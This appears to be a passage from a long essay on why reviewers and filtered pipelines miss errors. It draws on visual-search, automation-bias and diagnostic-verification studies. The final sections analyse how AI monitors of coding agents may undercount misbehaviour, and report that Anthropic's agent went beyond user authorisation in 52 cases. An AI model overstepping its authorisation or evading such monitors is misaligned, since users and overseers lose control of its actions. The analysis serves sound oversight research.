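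In one part of the experiment, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate. At 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three quarters of its reviews. At 5%, it checked every figure in just over half of them, and at 10% and above it always did. Across all the rates, it checked either nothing or everything in 96% of reviews. It switched from usually checking nothing to usually checking everything between 2% and 5%, close to the threshold implied by the costs in the instructions.

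The experiment tested one model that followed the arithmetic in its instructions, so it isn't evidence about people. People in search experiments look at every display and still miss rare targets, whereas the model first decided whether looking was worthwhile. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. The experiment also can't show whether the model overlooks more errors when they are rare, because there were no wrong briefs at 2% and only one at 5%.

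The stated error rate can greatly affect a review. When 30% of the briefs were wrong but the model reviewing them was told 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and nine wrong figures got through. When it was told the true rate, none got through. Adding a warning that the 3% rate was unverified barely helped. In many of those reviews, the model noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

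### Planting errors for reviewers to find

If reviewers miss errors because they expect few, an organisation could plant some. Airports in many countries do this with Threat Image Projection, software that adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners when they have found one. Planted errors can also measure how well reviewers perform, but they are only a remedy if they help reviewers find real errors.

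The prevalence effect has resisted most other remedies. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slower responses and a second searcher, and only one increased the detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy, short bursts of searching in which targets were common and searchers got feedback, also raised false alarms. When Kunar and colleagues misled students in a mammogram task by telling them they were missing about 40% of the cancers, twice the supposed average, the students missed fewer but raised more false alarms, and their d′ didn't change.

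Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success by scattering planted targets throughout the task. Students searched for letters that appeared on 10% of ordinary trials, and the researchers added 50 trials with a target. In all four experiments, the students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In the fourth, the share found rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. Planted targets helped even without feedback, which suggests they worked by making targets seem more common.

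The improvement was narrow, though. When people searched for both Ts and Os but the researchers planted only one of the letters, people got no better at finding the other. This may be because, as eye tracking showed, people given planted targets looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often but didn't inspect more of the display.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared using a second reader with adding images that contain planted targets. In the usual Australian arrangement, two people read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. In the alternative, one person read each image and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target, raising the share with targets from 4% to 44%. Students tried both arrangements on simulated images. They probably found more targets with the planted images, but when the targets were fuzzy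 discs resembling tumours, false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%. Chen and Howe found no convincing gain in d′ and advised against a clinical trial.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different comparisons and different tasks. Becker and colleagues compared planting targets with doing nothing, while Chen and Howe compared it with having a second person check, which is a tougher standard. A T among Ls is unmistakable once someone looks straight at it, so directing people's eyes to the right places helps. A fuzzy disc on a noisy background is hard to identify even when someone looks straight at it, and people who expect more targets just say "yes" more often. Planting should therefore work best for errors that reviewers would recognise at once if they read the item properly, such as a command to delete a production database. It is less likely to help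 with a summary that slightly overstates its evidence.

The planted errors must also resemble the real ones. Chen and Howe describe an earlier experiment in which frequent water bottles did not help people find a rare gun, although frequent tools of one kind did help them find a rare tool of another kind. Making planted errors realistic is difficult in passed-only review, because the remaining errors are the ones that the filter failed to recognise and that its designers may know least about.

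Planting enough errors also takes time. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, a quarter of all trials contained a target, including the planted ones. To match that share in the 950 answers that passed the invented filter, someone would have to plant about 300 errors and make sure none reached customers. Checking them at a minute each would add five hours to the reviewer's work. If the reviewer had missed one of the ten real errors because errors were rare, planting more would recover at most that one.

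## Do reviewers look less carefully when a machine has checked first?

In most of the experiments on rare targets, nobody had searched the displays before the participants did. A reviewer at the end of a pipeline knows that software has already checked the items, and might take less care for that reason alone, regardless of how common errors are. Psychologists have studied two ways this can happen, social loafing and automation bias. Reviewers might also reasonably spend less time on a good filter's output because it needs less checking.

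*Social loafing* means putting less effort into a task in a team than when working alone. For example, people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when they are in a group. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner does the job well, and when their own work only duplicates the partner's. All three conditions often apply to a person checking after a good filter.

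*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people in older studies of aviation and monitoring tasks overlooked problems that a system had failed to flag and acted on its wrong advice. Hiding the machine's verdict should separate automation bias from loafing, because reviewers who know only that a machine has checked can still loaf but have no verdict to defer to.

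A reviewer who does neither may still check a good filter's output quickly, because there is less to find. Lijo calculates how long checking is worthwhile if a draft contains at most one serious error, and the chance of not yet having found it shrinks exponentially as the reviewer reads:

checking time = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

Here q is the share of drafts with an error, κ is the average time it takes to find one, R is the time to repair it, and c is the time lost later if the error gets through. Checking isn't worth the time when q is below q†. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten minutes to repair, and a missed one takes up ten hours later, so q† is about 0.85%.

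| Drafts with an error | Time worth spending on each | Errors caught | Drafts that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 15% | 0.85% |

As the drafts improve, the reviewer's catch rate falls sharply, even though the reviewer is doing what the organisation should want. So a low catch rate after a good filter doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is careless.

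A reviewer who underestimates the error rate, however, will check too little. Someone who believes that 1% of drafts contain an error, when 10% do, will spend 50 seconds on each draft and let 8.5% of drafts go out with an error. That saves 12 minutes of checking per draft, but the later damage turns the saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

A researcher could test whether reviewers are being sensible by telling them the true error rate or making misses more serious, then seeing whether they adjust. If reviewers are loafing, they should loaf less when colleagues can see who did what, even if error rates and stakes stay the same. Lijo discusses an earlier study in which consultants worked on a task chosen to be just beyond what an AI could do well. Those who used the AI were faster than those who didn't, but 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted it too much,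 or they may have judged that little depended on getting an exercise right. The published data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### A robot that missed five defects

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students in Berlin look for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Twenty-two worked alone. The other 20 received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly already marked the defects, though the researchers had scripted the marks. Students uncovered the blurred pictures by moving a small window over them with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student uncovered and for how long.

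Students who worked alone and students who worked after the robot both uncovered about nine tenths of each board. Both groups also sped up, from about 19 seconds per picture at the start to 11 by the end. Neither the time spent nor the area uncovered differed significantly between the groups. But of the five defects that the robot failed to mark, students working alone found 4.2 on average (85%), while those working after the robot found 3.3 (66%).

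Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students searched without taking in what they uncovered. They compare this with airline pilots who looked at a cockpit display without noticing that the autopilot was in the wrong mode. If so, ordinary loafing doesn't describe the students' behavior well, because they put in the time. Nor does a rational decision to save effort, because a reviewer who made that decision out of trust in the robot would have finished sooner.

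The gap appeared in the last of four blocks, the only one in which the robot left defects unmarked. Because the robot marked every defect for the first hour, nobody can tell whether the students working with it were inattentive from the start or lapsed after a long run of perfect marks. They had also never seen an unmarked defect before the last block, while students working alone had been finding defects throughout, so the prevalence effect could account for some of the gap.

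The evidence is also weaker than the reported p-value of 0.029 suggests. That figure matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The groups may also have differed from the start, because students signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, one on working with robots and one on visual inspection.

### Inspectors who saw a partner's marks

Cymek's 2024 experiments used human partners. Participants searched noisy images resembling mammograms for the letter E and had to ignore Fs. A tenth of the images contained an E. Some participants worked alone, and others as the first or second inspector in a pair.

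In the first experiment, with 60 people, second inspectors knew that someone had already searched the images but couldn't see the results. They showed no sign of loafing. They searched for about as long as people working alone and covered about the same area. They found 4.1 of the nine targets in each block and people working alone found 3.6, but the difference was not significant.

In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were correct for three blocks and then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked in the last block.

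| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Area searched | 89% | 91% | 87% |
| Targets found in the last block, of 9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| False alarms in the whole session | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

Second inspectors were significantly faster than first inspectors, but not significantly faster than people working alone. They raised significantly fewer false alarms than either group. The groups did not differ significantly in area or in targets found.

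These results give some support to the objection that reviewers can save effort without missing more. Second inspectors spent a fifth less time than first inspectors and made far fewer false alarms, without clearly missing more targets. But they found about three targets for every four that first inspectors found, and with 19 people in each group, a real loss of that size could easily go undetected. They may also have become more careful because every mark had disappeared, since theirs was the only group whose search area didn't shrink towards the end. Reviewers wouldn't have that reason to be careful with a filter that misses a few errors but flags the rest.

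Cymek summarises earlier experiments in which reviewers did check less carefully. Second readers spent less time on a document and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already checked it, but not when the first reader was less reliable. In a simulated chemical plant, where participants did three tasks at once, second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's ratings cut their checking substantially and missed more faulty products, unlike those who couldn't see the ratings. The competing tasks may explain why the effect was stronger there than in the letter search, and most people who approve AI output also have other work to do.

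A second check can help even when the reviewer is less attentive. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects (94.8%), and the students who checked after it raised the total to about 98.2%. If they had searched as well as students working alone, the total would have been 99.2%, so their inattention roughly doubled the number of defects missed. The robot and students together still found many more defects than students working alone, who found about 80%.

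### Checking a draft that contains errors

Much of what people now review is a finished piece of work, such as a diagnosis or a report on some code. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers to review small programs with planted problems, from duplicated code to logic bugs. The developers found a median of 50% of the problems, both when they worked without AI and when they started from a review written by ChatGPT.

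ChatGPT's reviews had already pointed out 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers added very little. If they had kept all of those and found half of the rest, they would have reported about 71%. The problems that ChatGPT missed may have been harder to find, which would explain part of the shortfall. But the developers also concentrated on the lines that ChatGPT had commented on, while those without its help spread their attention more widely. Starting from ChatGPT's review didn't save time either, because the developers had to work out what each comment meant and whether it was true.

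*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

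If the errors did no harm in the three untouched cases, and all cases were equally difficult, the physicians got about 62% of the tampered cases right. They evidently rejected much of the bad advice. The trial doesn't show how they would have done without AI, because the comparison group had good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy below the no-AI baseline.

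*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions from a supposed AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A clinic would soon stop using an AI that was wrong this often, and radiologists there might have learned to distrust it, which those in the experiment had little chance to do in 50 images.

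People leave errors in place to avoid extra work as well as out of deference. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check carbon-emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct the ones they rejected. They saw the same evidence either way, so the difference must come from the extra work. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably.

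Some studies find much less automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of the general public and 3.9% of US military cadets followed incorrect AI advice. The experiment didn't test whether people miss problems the AI fails to mention, which is the bigger concern when a reviewer reads items that a filter has passed. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts doing tasks that matched their jobs, while many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer.

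*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a similar result from a trial of AMIE, Google's medical AI. Cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of AMIE's answers. When cardiologists oversaw the system, they identified most of its fabrications, and together they and AMIE made fewer errors overall. The researchers hadn't planted the errors, though, so the count could have left out any that every cardiologist missed. Expertise helps, but it may not be enough, since Dratsch's radiologists were also doing a familiar task.

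Believing that a machine *wrote* something can make people look at it longer. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software engineers as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. On one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time they spent looking. Several engineers said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but the distance their eyes jumped between points, a measure of how closely someone reads, didn't change. Khojah and colleagues didn't measure whether the extra time helped anyone find the planted faults. In the circuit-board experiment, people spent equal time but got different results, so the time spent on a review doesn't prove that it was careful.

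### Hiding the verdict

Cymek's two experiments suggest that second inspectors work harder when they can't see the first inspector's marks. The benefit to the pair is less clear. In the last block, pairs found about 70% of the targets when marks were hidden and 67% when they were visible. Cymek also cites a mammography study in which radiologists detected marginally more cancers, and raised slightly more false alarms, when the first radiologist's result was hidden from the second.

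A designer can also show reviewers the machine's flags but hide its all-clears. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested this with 152 students, who searched mammograms for cancer. A simulated machine flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images. In two experiments, only flagged images carried a message. In two others, unflagged images also carried one, such as "Cancer Absent". Students missed more cancers when every image carried a message, and they made no fewer false alarms.

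The students had good reason to be more suspicious of flagged images, since 18% of those contained a cancer, compared with only 5% of the others. But an unflagged image was equally likely to contain a cancer whether the machine displayed "Cancer Absent" or nothing. The extra misses are therefore hard to explain as a sensible use of the machine's information, and look more like automation bias. This interpretation is somewhat uncertain because each experiment used different students, and in one of them students unexpectedly missed more of the flagged cancers than the unflagged ones.

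Hiding the machine's verdict from reviewers is practical only when they review every item. If they see only passed items or only flagged ones, they can infer the verdict from an item being in the queue. A designer could disguise it by mixing passed and flagged items in one queue, but reviewers would then have more to read.

### Judging first and answering for the result

Another remedy is to show the machine's verdict only after the reviewer has reached their own. Radiologists who used older detection software normally worked this way, reading the mammogram before switching on the marks. Patterson and Kunar report that in Kunar's laboratory experiments this order led to better cancer detection than showing the marks from the start. Tufano and colleagues suggest the same for code review but didn't test it. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which designs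 that made people think before accepting an AI's answer reduced over-reliance, but people liked them less. Judging first also loses most of the time the AI was supposed to save, since the reviewer does the whole job before seeing its answer.

There is less evidence that individual accountability helps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability. In Cymek's second experiment, first inspectors knew that their partner would see their marks, and they spent 17% longer on each image than people working alone, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also found somewhat more targets and raised more false alarms, but neither difference was significant.

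Paying people for accuracy doesn't seem to solve the problem. In Beck and colleagues' study, bonuses had no consistent effect on people checking emission figures. Feeling responsible may not be enough either, because people can't correct a lapse of attention they haven't noticed. In the circuit-board experiment, both groups said they felt responsible for the task and had done it very well.

A compulsory sign-off is a weak form of accountability if it requires only a click. Islam and colleagues built an AI system for literature reviews that required the user's approval at three points. After using it for about 15 minutes, 35% of 63 users said they had high trust in its summaries without further human checking. These are self-reports, and users may have checked more than their answers imply.

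Making errors quicker to find may do more than urging people to look for them. In Lijo's example, suppose that links from each figure to its source cut the average time to find an error from five minutes to two and a half. With errors in 10% of drafts, the time worth spending on each draft would fall from 12 minutes to about eight, and the share of drafts sent out with an error would halve, to 0.42%. Nobody has tested that prediction on human reviewers, but some of the participants left wrong emission figures in place to avoid correcting them, which suggests that small amounts of extra work matter.

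## Why do a filtered pipeline's own records overstate how well it works?

Few organisations run experiments on their reviewers. Most rely on the pipeline's own log, which lists what the filter flagged and what the reviewer decided. Suppose a reviewer reads only the 50 flagged answers in the invented batch, of which 40 are wrong and ten are sound. The reviewer recognises 36 of the errors and dismisses the other four as false alarms, along with the ten sound answers. The ten errors that the filter missed go out to customers, and two customers complain.

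| | According to the log | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the batch | 38 | 50 |
| Errors caught before sending | 36 | 36 |
| Share caught | 95% | 72% |
| False alarms by the filter | 14 | 10 |

The log overstates how well the pipeline works, even though nobody has falsified anything. It includes only the errors that someone found, and people looked almost entirely among the answers that the filter had flagged. The distortion that comes from checking mainly flagged items is called *verification bias*.

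The log also records the reviewer's verdicts as the truth. The reviewer therefore appears to have caught every flagged error, and the four errors they dismissed are counted as false alarms, which lowers the filter's apparent positive predictive value from 80% to 72%. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe a similar problem called incorporation bias, in which the standard for judging a test depends partly on the test itself. In one of their examples, researchers judged scans for faulty brain shunts (tubes that drain fluid) by whether surgeons, who had already seen the scans, decided to operate.

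### Biopsies for some patients but not others

Verification bias has two forms. In *partial verification*, some items never get a definitive check, and in *differential verification*, they get a weaker one. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives several reasons why doctors leave patients unchecked. A surgeon can take a sample from a bright spot on a scan for spreading cancer, but a clear scan shows no spot to sample. Other definitive tests are too dangerous for people who are probably healthy. In an automated pipeline, items usually go unchecked because the organisation installed the filter to avoid reading everything.

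*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates partial verification with 500 imaginary patients who have a scan for cancer. Most of those with an abnormal scan then have a biopsy, but few of the others do.

| | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
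| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 500 | 115 | 55 | 117 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, which looks like a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones, so most of the missed cancers are probably among people who never had a biopsy.

The last column applies a correction that the researchers Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983. It assumes that cancer is as common among the unbiopsied patients in each row as among the biopsied ones:

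abnormal scan: 100 × 50/75 ≈ 67 cancers

normal scan: 400 × 5/40 = 50 cancers

corrected sensitivity = 67 / (67 + 50) ≈ 57%

After correction, sensitivity falls and specificity rises from 58% to 91%. The uncorrected figures suggested that the scan rarely missed cancer but often raised false alarms. The corrected figures indicate that it misses nearly half the cancers and raises few false alarms.

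Corrections this large also occur with real patients. Pavlou and colleagues cite a study of heart scans in which the correction lowered sensitivity from 98% to 65% and raised specificity from 13% to 67%.

A single overall score can hide the bias completely. The diagnostic odds ratio, a common score, is the odds that a sick person tests positive divided by the odds that a healthy person does. For the 500 patients, it is 14 before and after the correction because the errors in sensitivity and specificity cancel. This may be why two reviews that Pavlou and colleagues cite found that partial verification had almost no effect on this score.

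Some medical AI has the same problem. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of tests for thyroid lumps, found that the most frequent source of bias was partial verification, meaning that the studies usually had a confirmed diagnosis only for lumps that surgeons removed. The review concludes that models trained and tested on those lumps probably look better than they would in ordinary practice.

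### What the correction takes for granted

The correction works only if the biopsied patients in each row are typical of that row. If doctors biopsied the 40 patients with normal scans because they had worrying symptoms, cancer is probably rarer among the other 360. If it were half as common there, the scan's true sensitivity would be about 71%. With no assumption about the unbiopsied patients, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 12% to 94%.

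De Groot and colleagues point out that researchers can't test this assumption without the missing diagnoses. A more flexible method, multiple imputation, predicts each missing diagnosis from everything known about the patient. It can allow for doctors checking patients with symptoms more often, but only if someone recorded the symptoms.

Even when the assumption holds, a few missed cases can change the corrected sensitivity a lot. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, it would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none, 100%. In a real study of a cervical cancer test using self-collected swabs, 122 of 435 women had the definitive examination and none was a missed case, so the corrected sensitivity was 100%. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%. The heart-scan study's estimate was much more stable because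 the study had found 32 missed cases. With 25 or 40, the corrected sensitivity would have been 68% or 62%, close to the 65% it reported.

Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, a tenth of whom had the disease, to see how unreliable the correction can be. They set the test's accuracy at 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Then they hid about 90% of the diagnoses, mostly those of people with low test scores, and applied the correction. Five runs on the same 5,000 people gave accuracy estimates from 0.55 to 0.85.

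Over 2,000 runs, the estimates averaged almost exactly the true value, but their 95% confidence intervals contained it only 77% of the time. The estimates were about as precise as those from a study of 100 people with known diagnoses would have been. Checking more people didn't help unless it uncovered more missed cases. When the simulation revealed 60% of the diagnoses but hardly any for people with low scores, the intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time. A good filter makes this problem worse because it leaves few missed errors to find.

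### When nobody checks what the filter passed

If doctors had biopsied none of the 400 patients with normal scans, the correction would require dividing zero by zero. The scan would have caught an estimated 67 cancers, but anywhere from 0 to 400 of the other patients could have had cancer too. The scan's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 14% to 100%, and no statistical method can narrow that range without information from outside the study.

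*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) analyses a situation very close to this one. In a prostate cancer study, 403 men had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a blood test, and those with any positive result were offered a biopsy. The study plan didn't include biopsies for men who were negative on all three. One such man had a biopsy because separate software had marked something on his MRI scan, but 220 others had none.

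That one biopsy made the correction possible. It evidently found no significant cancer, because the corrected total for all 403 men was only about 18 cases. The correction therefore counted the 220 others as having none either, which left MRI's sensitivity unchanged at 88%. If the one man had had significant cancer, the correction would have counted all 220 others as having it too, and MRI's sensitivity would have been about 7%.

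Another prostate study shows how many cases a screening threshold can leave uncounted. The blood test measures PSA, a protein made by the prostate, and doctors commonly offer a biopsy only when the level is above a threshold. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* warns that its own sensitivity figures are too high because men below the threshold had no biopsy. It cites a prevention trial in which 17% of men below the threshold had cancer. That trial offered every man a biopsy at the end, whatever his test results. According to *Getting It Right*, more than half the cancers in the trial's placebo group were in men whose blood tests and physical examinations had been normal throughout. Some of those cancers would never have caused harm, so the trial overstates how many important cancers the tests miss. But without biopsies for men with normal results,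 nobody would have known about the cancers in this group.

A log of flagged items still gives an accurate positive predictive value if reviewers judge correctly and the flagged items they check are typical of all flagged items. Among the 500 patients, this value is 67% with or without the correction. A company can also compare two filters by running both on the same answers and having people check everything that either one flags. If one filter finds 40 errors and the other 30, the first is a third more sensitive, however many errors both missed.

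### A weaker check for the rest

When some patients don't get the definitive test, researchers often rely on a simpler check, such as waiting to see whether the patient becomes ill. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of lung scans for blood clots that included 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results. Fifty-seven of them had the definitive test, an X-ray of the blood vessels, and 91% of those had no clot. The other 74 had no sign of a clot during a year of follow-up. Counting them as healthy raised the negative predictive value, the share of patients with these scan results who had no clot, from 91% to 96%. The investigators thought the true figure was probably closer to 96%, but the X-ray might have found clots in some of the 74.

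Checking cleared cases by waiting for symptoms can miss errors. De Groot and colleagues re-examined a study of whether patients who can fully straighten an injured elbow can safely skip an X-ray. Those who couldn't straighten it had an X-ray. The others got a phone call after seven to ten days, and were supposed to have an X-ray only if their answers suggested a fracture. Contrary to that plan, 181 patients who could straighten the elbow had an X-ray. When de Groot and colleagues used those patients to estimate what X-rays would have shown in the rest, the negative predictive value fell below the 97% that doctors wanted for ruling out a fracture. The estimate assumes that the 181 were typical of patients who could straighten the elbow.

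The cheaper check may sometimes measure something more useful. A laboratory can find a few inflamed cells in an appendix that would have healed without surgery, while follow-up shows whether the patient recovers. Similarly, customers' complaints miss many errors in AI-written answers, but the errors they reveal mattered to someone. De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each kind of check, and a company could likewise report errors found by reviewers separately from those found by customers.

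When flagged items get a stronger check than the rest (differential verification), sensitivity and specificity both tend to look too high. With partial verification, the errors in these two measures cancel out in the odds ratio, but here they don't. Pavlou and colleagues cite two reviews that compared studies with and without differential verification. In one, diagnostic odds ratios were 2.2 times as high in studies with differential verification as in other studies. In the other, they were 1.6 times as high, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

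### Errors that both checks miss

Under passed-only review, the reviewer is meant to catch what the filter missed. Errors that both miss are the hardest to count, because neither check records them. In *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010) worked out how this affects the second of two tests. They modelled their calculation on an American trial in which women with cancer in one breast had an MRI scan of the other after a normal mammogram. MRI's reported sensitivity in that trial was 91%.

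In the calculation, a mammogram detects 69 of every 100 cancers and misses 31. MRI finds 22 of those 31, or 71%, and both tests miss the other nine. Women who are negative on both tests have no biopsy, but about a tenth of them later have surgery or another examination that reveals the truth. The study therefore learns of 0.9 of the nine doubly missed cancers, on average, and counts the other 8.1 women as healthy:

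true sensitivity on the mammogram's misses = 22 / 31 ≈ 71%

sensitivity the study would report = 22 / (22 + 0.9) ≈ 96%

Ringham and colleagues put the bias at only 12% because they compare the 96% with MRI's sensitivity of 86% across all cancers. The relevant figure for someone deciding whether to add MRI after a normal mammogram is 71%, which the study would overstate by 25 percentage points.

The nine doubly missed cancers are an assumption, and not a very secure one. Ringham and colleagues based the number on the American trial, where MRI missed three of 33 known cancers. All 33 were cancers that the mammogram had missed, so the trial doesn't show what share of *all* cancers both tests miss. Changing the number shows how much depends on it:

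| Cancers missed by both, of 100 | MRI's true sensitivity on the mammogram's 31 misses | Sensitivity the study would report |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (roughly independent tests) | 87% | 99% |
| 9 | 71% | 96% |
| 20 | 35% | 85% |

The more the tests overlap, the less MRI adds and the more the study overstates its contribution. A programme with a nearly useless second check could therefore report that it works well.

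Longer follow-up brings the reported figure closer to the true one. In another breast-screening trial that Ringham and colleagues cite, both tests missed 81 of 335 cancers, and the investigators found these only because they had planned extra follow-up beyond the usual year. Without that follow-up, every sensitivity estimate in the trial would have been about a third too high.

The same thing happens if a reviewer reads the 950 answers that passed the invented filter and finds five of the ten remaining errors. Suppose customers later report one of the other five. The company then knows of six errors that got past the filter, and the reviewer caught five of them. The reviewer's sensitivity therefore appears to be 83%, when it is really 50%. The whole pipeline appears to catch 98% of errors, when it really catches 90%.

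### National screening programmes with misleading statistics

Cancer screening programmes have more resources than most companies for tracing their mistakes, and many can link their records to later diagnoses. They often count *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one is due. *Indicators to identify cancer screening providers with suboptimal case detection* (Lei, Falcaro and colleagues, 2025) found 20 different measures of how well European cervical and bowel cancer programmes detect disease. No measure was used by every programme, even among those screening for the same cancer.

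Counting interval cancers helps, but it introduces errors. Some of these cancers developed after the screening, and some that the screening missed aren't counted because they grow too slowly to cause symptoms before the next screening. The count also comes years late, so a programme may be slow to discover that one of its laboratories is performing badly.

Some measures calculate the disease found by screening as a share of that disease plus interval cancers, even though screening also looks for precancerous changes that cause no symptoms. Cervical screening programmes often find more than 100 precancerous lesions for every interval cancer. A programme that found exactly 100 for every interval cancer would score 99%, even if it missed half the lesions, because most missed lesions don't turn into cancer before the next screening.

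Another measure adds lesions found at the next screening to the count of earlier misses. This seems sensible, but Lei and colleagues point out that it flatters poor providers, because they will miss many of the same lesions again. Suppose a provider's true sensitivity is *s*, every missed lesion is still there at the next screening, and no new ones appear. The provider's score is then:

s / (s + (1 − s) × s) = 1 / (2 − s)

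A provider with a true sensitivity of 80% scores 83%, while one with a true sensitivity of 20% scores 56%. No provider that finds any lesions can score below 50%. A company that measured its filter's misses by running the same filter again would overstate its performance even more, because a filter that always gives the same verdict on the same item would appear to miss nothing.

### OpenAI's monitor and the incidents that employees reported

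OpenAI uses a model to monitor its internal coding agents and sends suspicious sessions to people for review. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), the monitor had examined tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 led to moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing the system. No real session triggered the highest level. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, and others that nobody had reported.

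The monitor found incidents that nobody had reported, which is good evidence that it catches some that employees miss. Its perfect score on reported incidents is harder to interpret. Those reports are valuable because they came from outside the monitor, but Tarre doesn't say how many there were. With ten reports, the monitor's true sensitivity to incidents of that kind could be as low as 69%, while with 100 it would probably be at least 96%.

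Employees are also likely to report the incidents that are easiest to notice. Suppose agents misbehave obviously in 20 sessions and subtly in 80, and the monitor catches all the obvious cases and half the subtle ones. Its sensitivity is 60%, but if employees report only the obvious cases, it catches 100% of what they report.

The low number of alerts isn't conclusive either, because a monitor that misses most misbehaviour also raises few alerts. If just one in 10,000 of the unflagged sessions deserved a moderate alert, the monitor would have missed at least 1,000 such sessions, or at least half of all those that deserved one. Similarly, the absence of highest-severity alerts is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have recognised serious scheming.

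OpenAI acknowledged this limit in March 2026, saying it could not yet confidently measure the monitor's misses on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests. The monitor performed perfectly in a separate test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI noted that the test was easier than real use in several ways. Staff who deliberately tested the monitor presumably know how many attempts they made, so OpenAI could calculate a miss rate for those attempts, but it would only measure how well the monitor detects tricks the staff had thought of.

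### Fifty-two actions that somebody noticed

Anthropic's 17% miss rate for auto mode comes from 52 real cases where its coding agent went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic took these cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes any action that an employee approved without noticing the danger and that nobody questioned later.

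This could bias the miss rate in either direction. The unnoticed actions may be subtler, in which case auto mode probably misses more of them. But employees may have refused some of the 52 based on knowledge of the project that the classifier didn't have, which would make those cases unusually hard for it. Anthropic doesn't say who or what flagged the others. If it was another AI model, the set may lean towards cases that are easy for AI models.

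The set is particularly unsuitable for comparing auto mode with human approval. When an employee refused an action, the human check had worked by definition, and actions that the check missed could enter the set only if someone noticed them later. A person's score on these 52 actions would therefore be a poor guide to how many dangerous actions people usually catch.

The figures do show that auto mode misses some actions that people recognised as going too far. Readers can also use them to compare the classifier's two stages, because both stages judged the same actions.

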